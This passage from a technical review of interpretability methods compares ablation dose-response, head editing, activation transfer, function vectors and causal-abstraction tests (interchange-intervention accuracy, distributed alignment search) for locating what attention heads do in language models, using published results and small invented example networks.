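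| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | Flat within error |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | Flat within error |

Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup name mover, although it is not one of the original eight. *Conditional Co-Ablation* independently picked it out as a likely backup.

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected of a copy-suppression head. Head 11.10's response seems to curve because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. Dosing 10.7 along with the name movers made 11.10's response almost straight.

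The researchers conclude that the reported backups were cases of released opposition, not of dormant heads switching on.

### Recruitment or release

A component can have a negative slope and still support the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0, one of the original name movers, is the clearest example. It supports "Mary" on an ordinary run, but it counts as a counterweight because it contributes more when the other two name movers are weakened. The true/false task has similar cases. For example, one direction in a head in layer 22 of the Mistral model contributes about 0.22 to the correct verdict normally and 0.30 when the signal is gone.

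Even a completely dormant backup could follow the law. In the network constructed for the proof, the backup contributes w(1 − q). If q could fall gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution would rise linearly from 0 to w. The backup would then have a negative slope in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, even though it had never opposed the answer and the primary component had only been suppressing it.

"Release" can therefore mean that a component stops pushing against the answer, or that it becomes active because the primary component no longer suppresses it. Only the first kind of component is a counterweight in the sense that it opposes another component in the undisturbed network. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher needs to know the component's contribution at λ = 1 as well as its slope.

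*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports direct effects on the lead of "Mary" that suggest both happen in GPT-2 small:

| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

As a group, the backups already gave "Mary" a little support, and this roughly tripled. The other heads, which include both negative name movers, went from opposing "Mary" to supporting it slightly. Their total rose by 1.16 logits and the backups' total by 1.11, so the two groups contributed about equally to the compensation. The figures do not show how much each of the other heads contributed.

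Another result suggests that the backups respond gradually rather than switching on. The paper that introduced the co-ablation score also turned the name movers down in steps of 25%. With the name movers intact, ablating a known backup caused an average loss of 0.047 logits. At the successive steps, the loss was 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups became more important by almost the same amount each time, with no threshold at which they suddenly began to work. This is consistent with a fixed connection whose effect varies with its input, but equally consistent with backups that the name movers normally suppress.

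The two studies seem to conflict over head 10.6, but they used different interventions. Removing the three name movers tripled head 10.6's direct effect on the lead, yet the head's response to the doses was nearly flat. Swapping the names changes which name the name movers copy, while zero ablation stops them from copying anything. Both sentences in a pair have a name to copy, so a dose between them preserves whatever the two cases share. If a completion signal keeps head 10.6 inactive, as in the iterative inference hypothesis, zero ablation would remove that signal and the doses would not.

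This cannot explain every backup, because Wang and colleagues found theirs with mean ablation, which they note preserves the information that a head is outputting a name. The flat response may also depend on how the contribution is measured. When Ahmad and colleagues used the reference values from the true/false task, all ten heads had slopes reliably different from zero, although the lines predicted the other doses less well.

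### Experiments that could settle it

A more selective freezing test could show how much of the compensation comes from each source. After removing the name movers, researchers could freeze only the two negative name movers, then only the backups, and then both. If freezing the negative name movers alone undid most of the recovery, weaker opposition from those heads would be the better explanation for this task. If freezing the backups alone undid most of it, the recovery would come mostly from heads that copied the name more after the removal. Freezing both would show whether one group responds when the other cannot.

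Another useful experiment would vary the part of a name mover's signal that specifies the name separately from the part common to all names. Reducing only the common part by degrees would test whether heads such as 10.6 respond to the absence of copying.

Neither study rules out a true switch, a component that does not respond to small changes in the primary component's signal and becomes active only when most of that signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such a component would contradict their account. Finding one would require testing several doses close to the intact state, because a line through a few widely spaced points could hide a flat stretch at the beginning.

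## Evidence from editing a component or moving its activity to another prompt

Researchers can change a component's output, rather than remove the component, and see whether the behaviour changes as they intended. They may edit the output, setting it to something they designed or trained, or replace it with the component's output on another prompt. If editing one head makes a model truthful, this can seem to show that the model's truthfulness resides in that head. This approach also seems to avoid the problem of backups, because no component is missing.

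### Making a model more truthful

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference. They started from an existing method that makes a model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

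1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record each head's output at the end of the text.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer was true. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones.
4. While the model answers new questions, add a multiple of this difference to the head's output at every token.

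Wang and Veitch scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so a model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers. Editing the 16 probed heads worked much better than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. This may not mean the probed heads are special, because the same recordings determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the difference in step 3 may be mostly noise, and the edit may fail for that reason rather than because the head is the wrong place to edit.

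For a fairer comparison, Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each choice of heads. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and π(y) the probability after the edit. For a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question, the training brings

log [ (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

close to a fixed positive target. True answers become more likely relative to false ones, but only up to a point. In each layer, the edit adds to the residual stream the vector

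(a · o) Σ W_h b_h.

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training fits a and the vectors b_h. Each b_h determines what the edit writes through head h, and a · o determines how strongly. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set b_h to zero for all the others. Their benchmark was the same training without this restriction, which they treat as finetuning the whole model.

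The best edit at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as finetuning the whole model. However, the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, even though the same heads had done badly with the simpler edit. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Edits at five of them matched the finetuned model, though none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

The single-head result is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The restriction applies to b_h but not to a, so the edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The probed heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. These heads may be connected somehow with what the model "knows", though Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence of localization either.

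### Why control does not show where the work is done

Editing a head's output can produce a behaviour even if the head does not normally produce it. Later layers in a transformer respond to the sum in the residual stream, regardless of which head contributed what. If a certain vector leads those layers to produce truthful answers, editing any head that can write something close to that vector can have the same effect. Training can find such a vector even if the head never writes it on ordinary text.

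A successful edit therefore shows what a head can be made to do, which in Cummins's terms is a capability and not yet a function. The edit may also violate Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires a component's activity in an experiment to resemble its normal activity. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that success in overwriting a fact at a given layer was essentially unrelated to how strongly patching had localized the fact to that layer.

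The model Wang and Veitch studied could rely on the probed heads for ordinary truthful answers and still respond to signals injected elsewhere, so their result does not show that those heads are unused. An edit would be better evidence of localization if it succeeded at one site and failed at others after researchers had searched equally hard for the best edit at each. Even then, it would show only that the behaviour is unusually easy to control from that site.

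### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke separates four properties of a head that researchers often run together:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Repair in the same prompt:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output undoes the damage.
- **Transfer to another prompt:** the head's output from one prompt makes the model perform the same computation on a different prompt.

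The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times.

To test necessity, Quirke zero-ablated heads and looked for those whose removal harmed one family much more than the others. This test is more likely to pick out heads that lack effective backups, so the name movers in GPT-2 small might well fail it.

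A classifier could identify the task family from the combined outputs of the five best heads for a task with 76% to 93% accuracy. It did as well or better with random heads from the same layers, so this test does not single out the heads that the ablations found. Information that a classifier can read from a model's activity also need not provide a way to control the model. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model on number puzzles that require searching and backtracking. Classifiers could predict from the model's activity whether it would reach a correct answer, but adding the corresponding directions did not consistently improve its reasoning.

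The repair test is informative only when a head's output is restored at some positions and not others. Restoring it at every position must undo all the damage, because the model is then intact again. If restoring the output over the question is enough, the head is needed while the model processes the question. If the output has to be restored over the answer, the head supports the answer more directly. In Qwen's arithmetic, for example, restoring head 23.12 over the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it over the question repaired only 2%.

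### The time-arithmetic heads

Qwen's clock-time tasks seemed promising for transferring a head's activity to another prompt. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task family was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. In the repair test, restoring the output of head 0.0, the most important of the five, over the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6%. These results could suggest that the rest of the model uses this head's output to select which operation to perform.

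To see what transfer would require, consider two questions:

- Source: what time is it 2 hours after 3:00?
- Target: what time is it 2 hours before 3:00?

If head 0.0 carries the instruction to add, moving its output from an addition question (the source) to a subtraction question (the target) should make the source answer, "5:00", more likely and the target answer, "1:00", less likely. In the experiment, moving the head's output from addition questions to subtraction questions raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, which, taken alone, appears to support the hypothesis.

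Quirke then ran a control in which both questions required the same operation but differed in other respects. This patch could not transfer a different operation, yet it raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.338. It also raised the log-probability of other candidate answers, including impossible ones. The head's output therefore carried a broad effect of the source prompt, not a specific instruction to add. This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where its input comes directly from the tokens, before any other part of the model has computed what the question requires.

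Other heads showed the same combination of good repair and poor transfer. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the source answer:

| Model and task | Head | Repaired over the question | Repaired over the answer | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | 6% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | −2% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | 21% | −0.210 |
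| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −2% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | −2% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | 0% | +0.126 |

Quirke also counted a transfer as successful only if it changed the model's top-ranked answer, and did so more than the controls did. No head passed all four tests.

### Limits of the negative results

The full transfer test, with its controls, covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family. These include every model and every family, but each family has only 25 items and a fixed template. The main tests cover attention heads, so neurons or directions in the residual stream could still carry the instruction.

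Quirke also had to check that the method could detect a transferable state where one exists. In one positive control, adding a vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80%. The prompt did not specify what to do, so the vector only had to supply missing information. When the prompt explicitly requested the opposite, the same vector left success at 0%.

A second control used a two-layer model trained to add and subtract. Quirke trained it from three random starting points, and only one of the resulting models developed a compact state that clearly carried the choice of operation. This state was a vector in the residual stream, not the output of a head. In that model, the intervention overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

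Neither control therefore shows that the method can detect an instruction carried by a head in a large model when the target prompt contains a different request, as in the failed transfers. Those failures are evidence against the tested heads carrying a strong instruction that still works in another prompt, but they do not rule out a weaker signal that the rest of the prompt overrides.

### Function vectors

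Some internal states do transfer. A language model can often infer a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it may continue with "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that makes a model perform such a task without the examples:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
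2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They selected the heads with the largest average rise over many tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a particular task is its function vector.

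They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of its 448 heads. When the model was given a question without examples, adding the vector raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

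The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J included the antonym of x in its next five tokens 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it. The wording cues a synonym, so a function vector can sometimes overcome a conflicting cue, unlike the vector in Quirke's test.

Function vectors support a claim about a group of heads. Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of ten or more heads into a vector and transferred it to other prompts. The vector does not perform the task by itself. It has much less effect when added in the late layers, which suggests that the components after that point have to carry out the task it specifies. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used between 16 and 80 heads for newer models. Its vectors worked mainly when taken from particular tokens,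 such as the colon before an answer, and did not make Gemma 3 models perform a task when the prompt had no examples.

Transfer can also carry over the language or format of the source prompt along with the intended task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for the same task taken from different prompt formats, such as open questions and multiple choice, and found them nearly orthogonal. In one case, the intended output from a Llama model was the English antonym of "salty". The vector from English examples promoted "sweet", while the vector from French examples promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice examples promoted an opening bracket.

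### Different criteria select different heads

Opiełka and colleagues instead looked for heads that represent a task in the same way whatever the format. They checked whether a head's outputs were more similar for prompts that shared a concept, such as "antonym", than for prompts that did not. In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads by this criterion were among the top five by causal effect. The sum of the format-independent heads' outputs promoted "sweet" in all three versions of the "salty" case, but it worked only when the prompt already contained examples of the concept.

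Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The format-independent heads may recognise the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the format-independent heads may form a backup circuit. Conditional co-ablation, which measures whether a head matters more once others are ablated, could help distinguish the two explanations.

The same disagreement affects the well-known claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

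Heads that ranked high on the induction score nevertheless tended to rank fairly high on the function-vector score, and vice versa. This overlap had made the results of earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks learned from examples fell about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

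Which heads count as the mechanism of in-context learning depends on how researchers define and measure it. Earlier researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing induction heads impaired in-context learning more than removing function-vector heads in the larger models, although the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Even on a single task, the effect of removing heads can depend heavily on how they were chosen. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They ranked heads in several ways and removed them in order. Removing heads in order of causal effect lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads did. The largest extra drop was 21 points for heads that represented the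 abstract pattern and 13 for heads whose outputs resembled human brain activity.

The result also depends on how many components researchers search. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a programming language. They ranked heads and MLP layers by the effect of ablating them, then searched the top of the ranking for a set whose activity would push the model towards another language when moved into a Python prompt. When they searched the top 12, they found a set that beat random sets of the same size in 1 of 15 cases. When they searched the top 40, they found one in 6 of 15. Across all the cases with this type of prompt, moving the activity made the model prefer the other language in only 2 of 45. The receiving prompt named Python, so the activity had to override a stated instruction, as in Quirke's experiments.

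Successful transfer also does not identify a unique set of heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) chose heads by how far their outputs depart from what the heads' average attention would predict. Function vectors from these heads transferred about as well as those from heads chosen by causal effect.

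### Whether transfer is a fair demand

Whether a head should pass a transfer test depends on its proposed role. If head 0.0 carries an instruction to add, moving its output into other suitable prompts should make the model more likely to add. If the transfer does no better than a matched control, that is evidence against the claim.

A name mover has a different kind of role, and it would fail Quirke's test even though it copies names. On the usual sentence, its output promotes "Mary". Moving that output to a sentence about Alice and Bob should promote "Mary" there too, because the move transfers the answer rather than the computation that produced it. A better test of the head's role is to redirect its attention to another name and see whether it copies that one.

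Redundancy can prevent a transplant from changing the model's output, just as it can with an ablation. In the clock-time example, the target question still contains the word "before" after researchers replace one head's output. Any other heads that respond to this word still indicate subtraction, and together they may outweigh the transplanted signal. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a prompt that doesn't specify the task, or by moving the outputs of several heads together.

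It is therefore fair to expect a head that carries a reusable instruction to have the same effect when its activity is moved to another prompt. This test is too strict for the claims that a head contributes to a behaviour or that the model relies on it in an ordinary run, because both can be true even if the head's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. A transfer that clearly beats its controls is stronger evidence than a trained edit, since it uses outputs that the model itself produces. But other heads may carry the same instruction, and some patches succeed through pathways that the model does not normally use. A more exact hypothesis would predict the result of each transfer, and interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often such predictions are right.

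## Evidence from interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. To apply it, researchers must write their hypothesis about a component as a small algorithm that predicts the result of every patch.

Researchers using causal abstraction ask which variable of an algorithm a component carries, and under which alignment map, as well as whether the component is responsible for a behaviour. The alignment map translates between the component's activity and the variable's values. In the indirect-object task, for example, researchers might hypothesise that S-inhibition head 8.6 carries a variable whose value is the repeated name. The head could pass a test for this variable but fail a test for another, such as the correct answer.

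### Causal models and constructive abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and an algorithm with a few named steps is also a causal model.

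Their main example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For instance, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- E₁ is true if w = x.
- E₂ is true if y = z.

It outputs "true" if E₁ = E₂.

An alignment between an algorithm H and a network L has two parts. It assigns to each variable X of the algorithm a group of the network's variables, and it gives each group a function that translates the group's joint activity into a value of X. The groups may not overlap, and some of the network's variables may belong to no group. Together, the functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if

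τ(L under intervention i) = H under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) on the algorithm. In other words, it makes no difference whether a researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm. Two models can give the same answers on every input and still fail this test.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it would pass the test for causal abstraction. The first four neurons of a hidden layer carry E₁, the other four carry E₂, and the alignment leaves out the later layers. Most trained networks don't match a causal model this exactly, so researchers need a graded measure of the match.

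### Interchange-intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the model runs on a base input b with component Z set to Z(s), its value on a source input s. The researcher then runs the algorithm on b with variable X set to X(s), and compares the two outputs.

Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (A, B, C, C), so the answer to both is "false". On the base, E₁ is true and E₂ is false. Replacing E₁ with its value from the source makes both variables false, so the algorithm outputs "true". A network that also outputs "true" after the corresponding patch cannot have just copied the source's answer.

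Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree:

IIA = average over (b, s) of 1[L(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; X ← X(s))].

The term 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If base and source were always the same input, IIA would be the network's ordinary accuracy.

The activity an input produces in Z stands for the value X has on that input, so the researcher does not have to choose the translation from activity to variable by hand. If two inputs produce identical activity in Z but different values of X, the translation fails and Z does not carry X.

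### Three networks with a dispensable component

The following networks are invented for illustration. Each takes an input V, which is either +1 or −1, and should output V. Each has two components, A and B, and outputs the sign of A + B. A sum of zero counts as a failure.

- **Network 1:** A = V and B = V.
- **Network 2:** A = V. B = V if A is 0; otherwise B = 0.
- **Network 3:** A = V. B = 2V if A differs from V; otherwise B = 0.

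Setting A to zero never changes the output, so ablating A does not distinguish the networks, even though A's role differs among them. In network 1, A and B both act and either would be enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. In networks 2 and 3, A alone produces the output on an ordinary run, and B is a backup.

The hypothesis is that A carries V, so giving A its value from the source should make the network output the source's V. If base and source are independent and both values of V are equally likely, the IIA is:

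| Intervention | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A alone | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Swap A, hold B at its undisturbed value on the base | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap A and B together | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the base has V = +1 and the source has V = −1. After the swap, A is −1. In network 1, B is still +1, so the sum is zero. In network 2, A is not zero, so B stays at 0 and the output is −1, as predicted. In network 3, A no longer matches the input, so B becomes +2 and the output is +1. If B is held at 0 instead, the output is −1.

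Every score in the table is at least 50% because V is the same for base and source in half of all pairs, and for these pairs the hypothesis correctly predicts that the swap has no effect. A component whose output is never used would also score 50%, as would B if the researcher swapped it alone. A score of 50% here is therefore no evidence that a component carries V. Counting only the pairs in which V differs turns every 50% in the table into 0% and leaves every 100% unchanged.

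Swapping A alone gives a perfect IIA in network 2 because the backup responds when A's signal is missing but not when it is wrong. (On the dose scale, zeroing A is a dose of 0 and swapping in the opposite value is a dose of −1.) A high IIA therefore does not rule out a backup. A low IIA also does not show that a component is unused, since A alone produces the behaviour in network 3 but scores no better than an unused component.

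Holding B fixed distinguishes network 3, where B's response hid A's contribution, from network 1, where B was already contributing. Swapping both components shows that together they carry V, but not how much each contributes. In networks 2 and 3, B's value on the source is 0, so the joint swap succeeds only because of A. None of the three interventions reveals the backup in network 2. To find it, a researcher would have to remove A's signal and measure B.

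### Distributed alignment search

So far each variable has belonged to a component or a group of components. But a network can also mix its variables across neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that receives p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are, in rounded numbers,

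h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This always gives the right answer.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ carries p. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Taking p from the source makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm predicts "true". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which sum to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

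The hypothesis fails only because the researcher chose the wrong coordinates. The neurons contain p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activity back gives one direction for p and another for q. Swapping along the direction for p changes both neurons, to 0.60 and 1.28, and the sum of 1.88 gives "true".

In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

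1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of directions that each variable may occupy.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the method swaps the activity along the current directions and runs the rest of the network.
3. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of W are the directions for one variable, at right angles and of length 1, the swap replaces the layer's activity on the base with

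h(b) + WWᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

Patching a single neuron is the special case in which W contains only that neuron's axis. A claim about one neuron therefore differs from a claim about a distributed variable only in the alignment map it allows.

### The hierarchical-equality network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality and asked whether it computes E₁ and E₂. In the first hidden layer, they obtained these scores:

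| Alignment | IIA |
|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 1.00 |
| Sets of neurons closest to those directions | 0.73 |
| Best sets of neurons found by search | 0.60 |

No set of neurons tested matched the algorithm well, but a rotation matched it perfectly. Even a single direction per variable scored 0.88, where chance is about 0.5. By the third layer, the DAS score had fallen to 0.50.

The test could also distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. One alternative stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. It solves the task perfectly, but its IIA was only about 0.5 in every layer.

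The negative result about neurons is weaker than the positive result about directions. The search covered only sets of adjacent neurons, and the neuron sets closest to the learned directions scored higher than the best sets it found.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, later had much more success with individual neurons. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on the same task. Swapping the original neurons gave an average IIA of 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS. They separately tested pairs that change the variable and pairs that do not, so agreement on unchanged pairs could not hide a failure.

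The two results are not directly comparable. Chang and colleagues used newly trained networks, could combine neurons from different layers, and could make a swap larger or smaller than the actual difference between source and base. An enlarged swap may push a neuron to a value that no input produces. Their result still shows that a failed search over neurons is poor evidence that a variable is distributed. But it does not support a one-neuron claim, because the method could combine up to 16 neurons for each variable.

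Directions with a perfect IIA can also encode something other than the variable being tested. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that seemed to encode the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search within those directions found that the identity of one word could be swapped separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The directions therefore encoded the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same check on the hierarchical-equality network scored about 0.5, so that network does not seem to represent E₁ as a pair of stored objects.

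### Finding the site

DAS needs a site to search, and trying every layer of a large model is slow. PLOT narrows the search by comparing effects:

1. Swap each variable of the algorithm on many pairs of inputs and record how the output changes.
2. Swap the activity at each candidate site on the same pairs and record how the network's output changes.
3. Match variables to sites with similar records, using optimal transport, a method of pairing two collections at the lowest total cost.
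4. Use other pairs to decide how many sites to combine and how strongly to change them, then test the result on new pairs.

The candidates can be neurons, groups of neurons, directions or whole layers. The method can also start with layers and then search inside the best ones.

Chang and colleagues applied this to a recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers, looking for the variables that carry a 1 to the next column. Groups of original neurons reached an IIA of 0.792, the directions along which activity varied most reached 0.936, and DAS reached 0.991. The choice of coordinates mattered a good deal here, unlike in hierarchical equality.

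They also tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers, on multiple-choice questions such as what colour the sky is. Their algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then the letter beside it. Running DAS only in the layers that PLOT selected took 25 minutes and gave an average IIA of 0.875, compared with about eight and a half hours and 0.896 when running it in all layers.

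In the only run for which the paper lists layers, both approaches placed the position variable in layer 17. For the letter variable, PLOT chose layer 24 and the full search chose layer 20, although the average IIA for the letter was 0.87 with either approach. The residual stream passes information forward, so a variable can be available at several layers. A high IIA at one layer therefore does not show that the variable is only there, or identify the heads that wrote it into the stream.

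### Patches through a dormant pathway

Training can also find a direction that works by a route the network does not normally use. Another invented network shows how. Its input V is again +1 or −1, and it has three neurons:

- a = V
- c = V
- d = 0 on every input

The output is the sign of a + 2d, so nothing reads c. On ordinary runs, a alone determines the answer.

Suppose a researcher studies only c and d. Swapping either neuron, or both, never changes the output, so IIA is 50%. Suppose the researcher instead swaps along the single direction that weights c and d equally. When V is +1 on the base and −1 on the source, c is lower by 2 on the source and d is the same on both. The swap spreads this difference over the two neurons, changing each by −1. Since d is now −1, the sum becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the output changes as predicted. IIA is 100%, although c has no influence on the output and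 d normally carries no information about V.

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda called this kind of result an "interpretability illusion" in a 2024 paper on patching subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists it among recent criticisms of causal abstraction and cites a reply by Wu and co-authors among the counterarguments.

One possible defence of learned directions is that a direction can include an unread part without being an illusion. If the example is changed so that d = V on ordinary runs, the same direction still scores 100% and still includes the unread neuron c, but the patch now gives d only values it has on real inputs, and the network normally uses d. The original patch is discredited because it switches on a neuron that is otherwise always 0.

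The two cases also differ when the researcher swaps c and d completely, with IIA at 50% in the original example and 100% in the changed one. A direction that works much better than the whole component containing it is therefore suspect. This comparison is not decisive, because swapping a whole component may also move other variables that interfere with the answer.

### Any algorithm for any network

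DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under interventions that use values from real inputs, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
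2. Different inputs never produce the same activity in any layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a flexible map identify which inputs the swapped values came from, and the third lets it convert those values into activity that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

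The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so the researchers also tried to learn them. On hierarchical equality, they repeated the DAS finding that rotations work in early layers and fail in the third. With more flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed. The most flexible maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

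They then studied the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order in both clauses. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although neither model could do the task.

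The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear maps can also mislead, since Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found that DAS, which uses a linear map, could raise IIA on a random network if its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input.

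The theorem is a weaker objection to a simple claim about one head or neuron, because swapping a component's whole output involves no learned map that could create the result. However, such a test may miss a variable spread over several components. A researcher who looks for a variable in learned directions inside a head faces the objection again and has to explain why those directions are acceptable.

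### Generalization as a further requirement

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever a suitable map exists. The map lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without being a good explanation.

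One example is a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing downstream uses D₁. The circuit never computes E₂, which records whether the second pair matches, but E₂ can be recovered because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂. A reversible translation therefore turns this circuit into the usual algorithm.

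However, the interventions are strange. To set E₁ to "true", the researcher must fix D₁ at "true" and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that checks only the second pair. Swapping D₁ alone would never change the output. It seems wrong to explain the circuit's answers by saying that it compares E₁ with E₂, even though the translation is exact.

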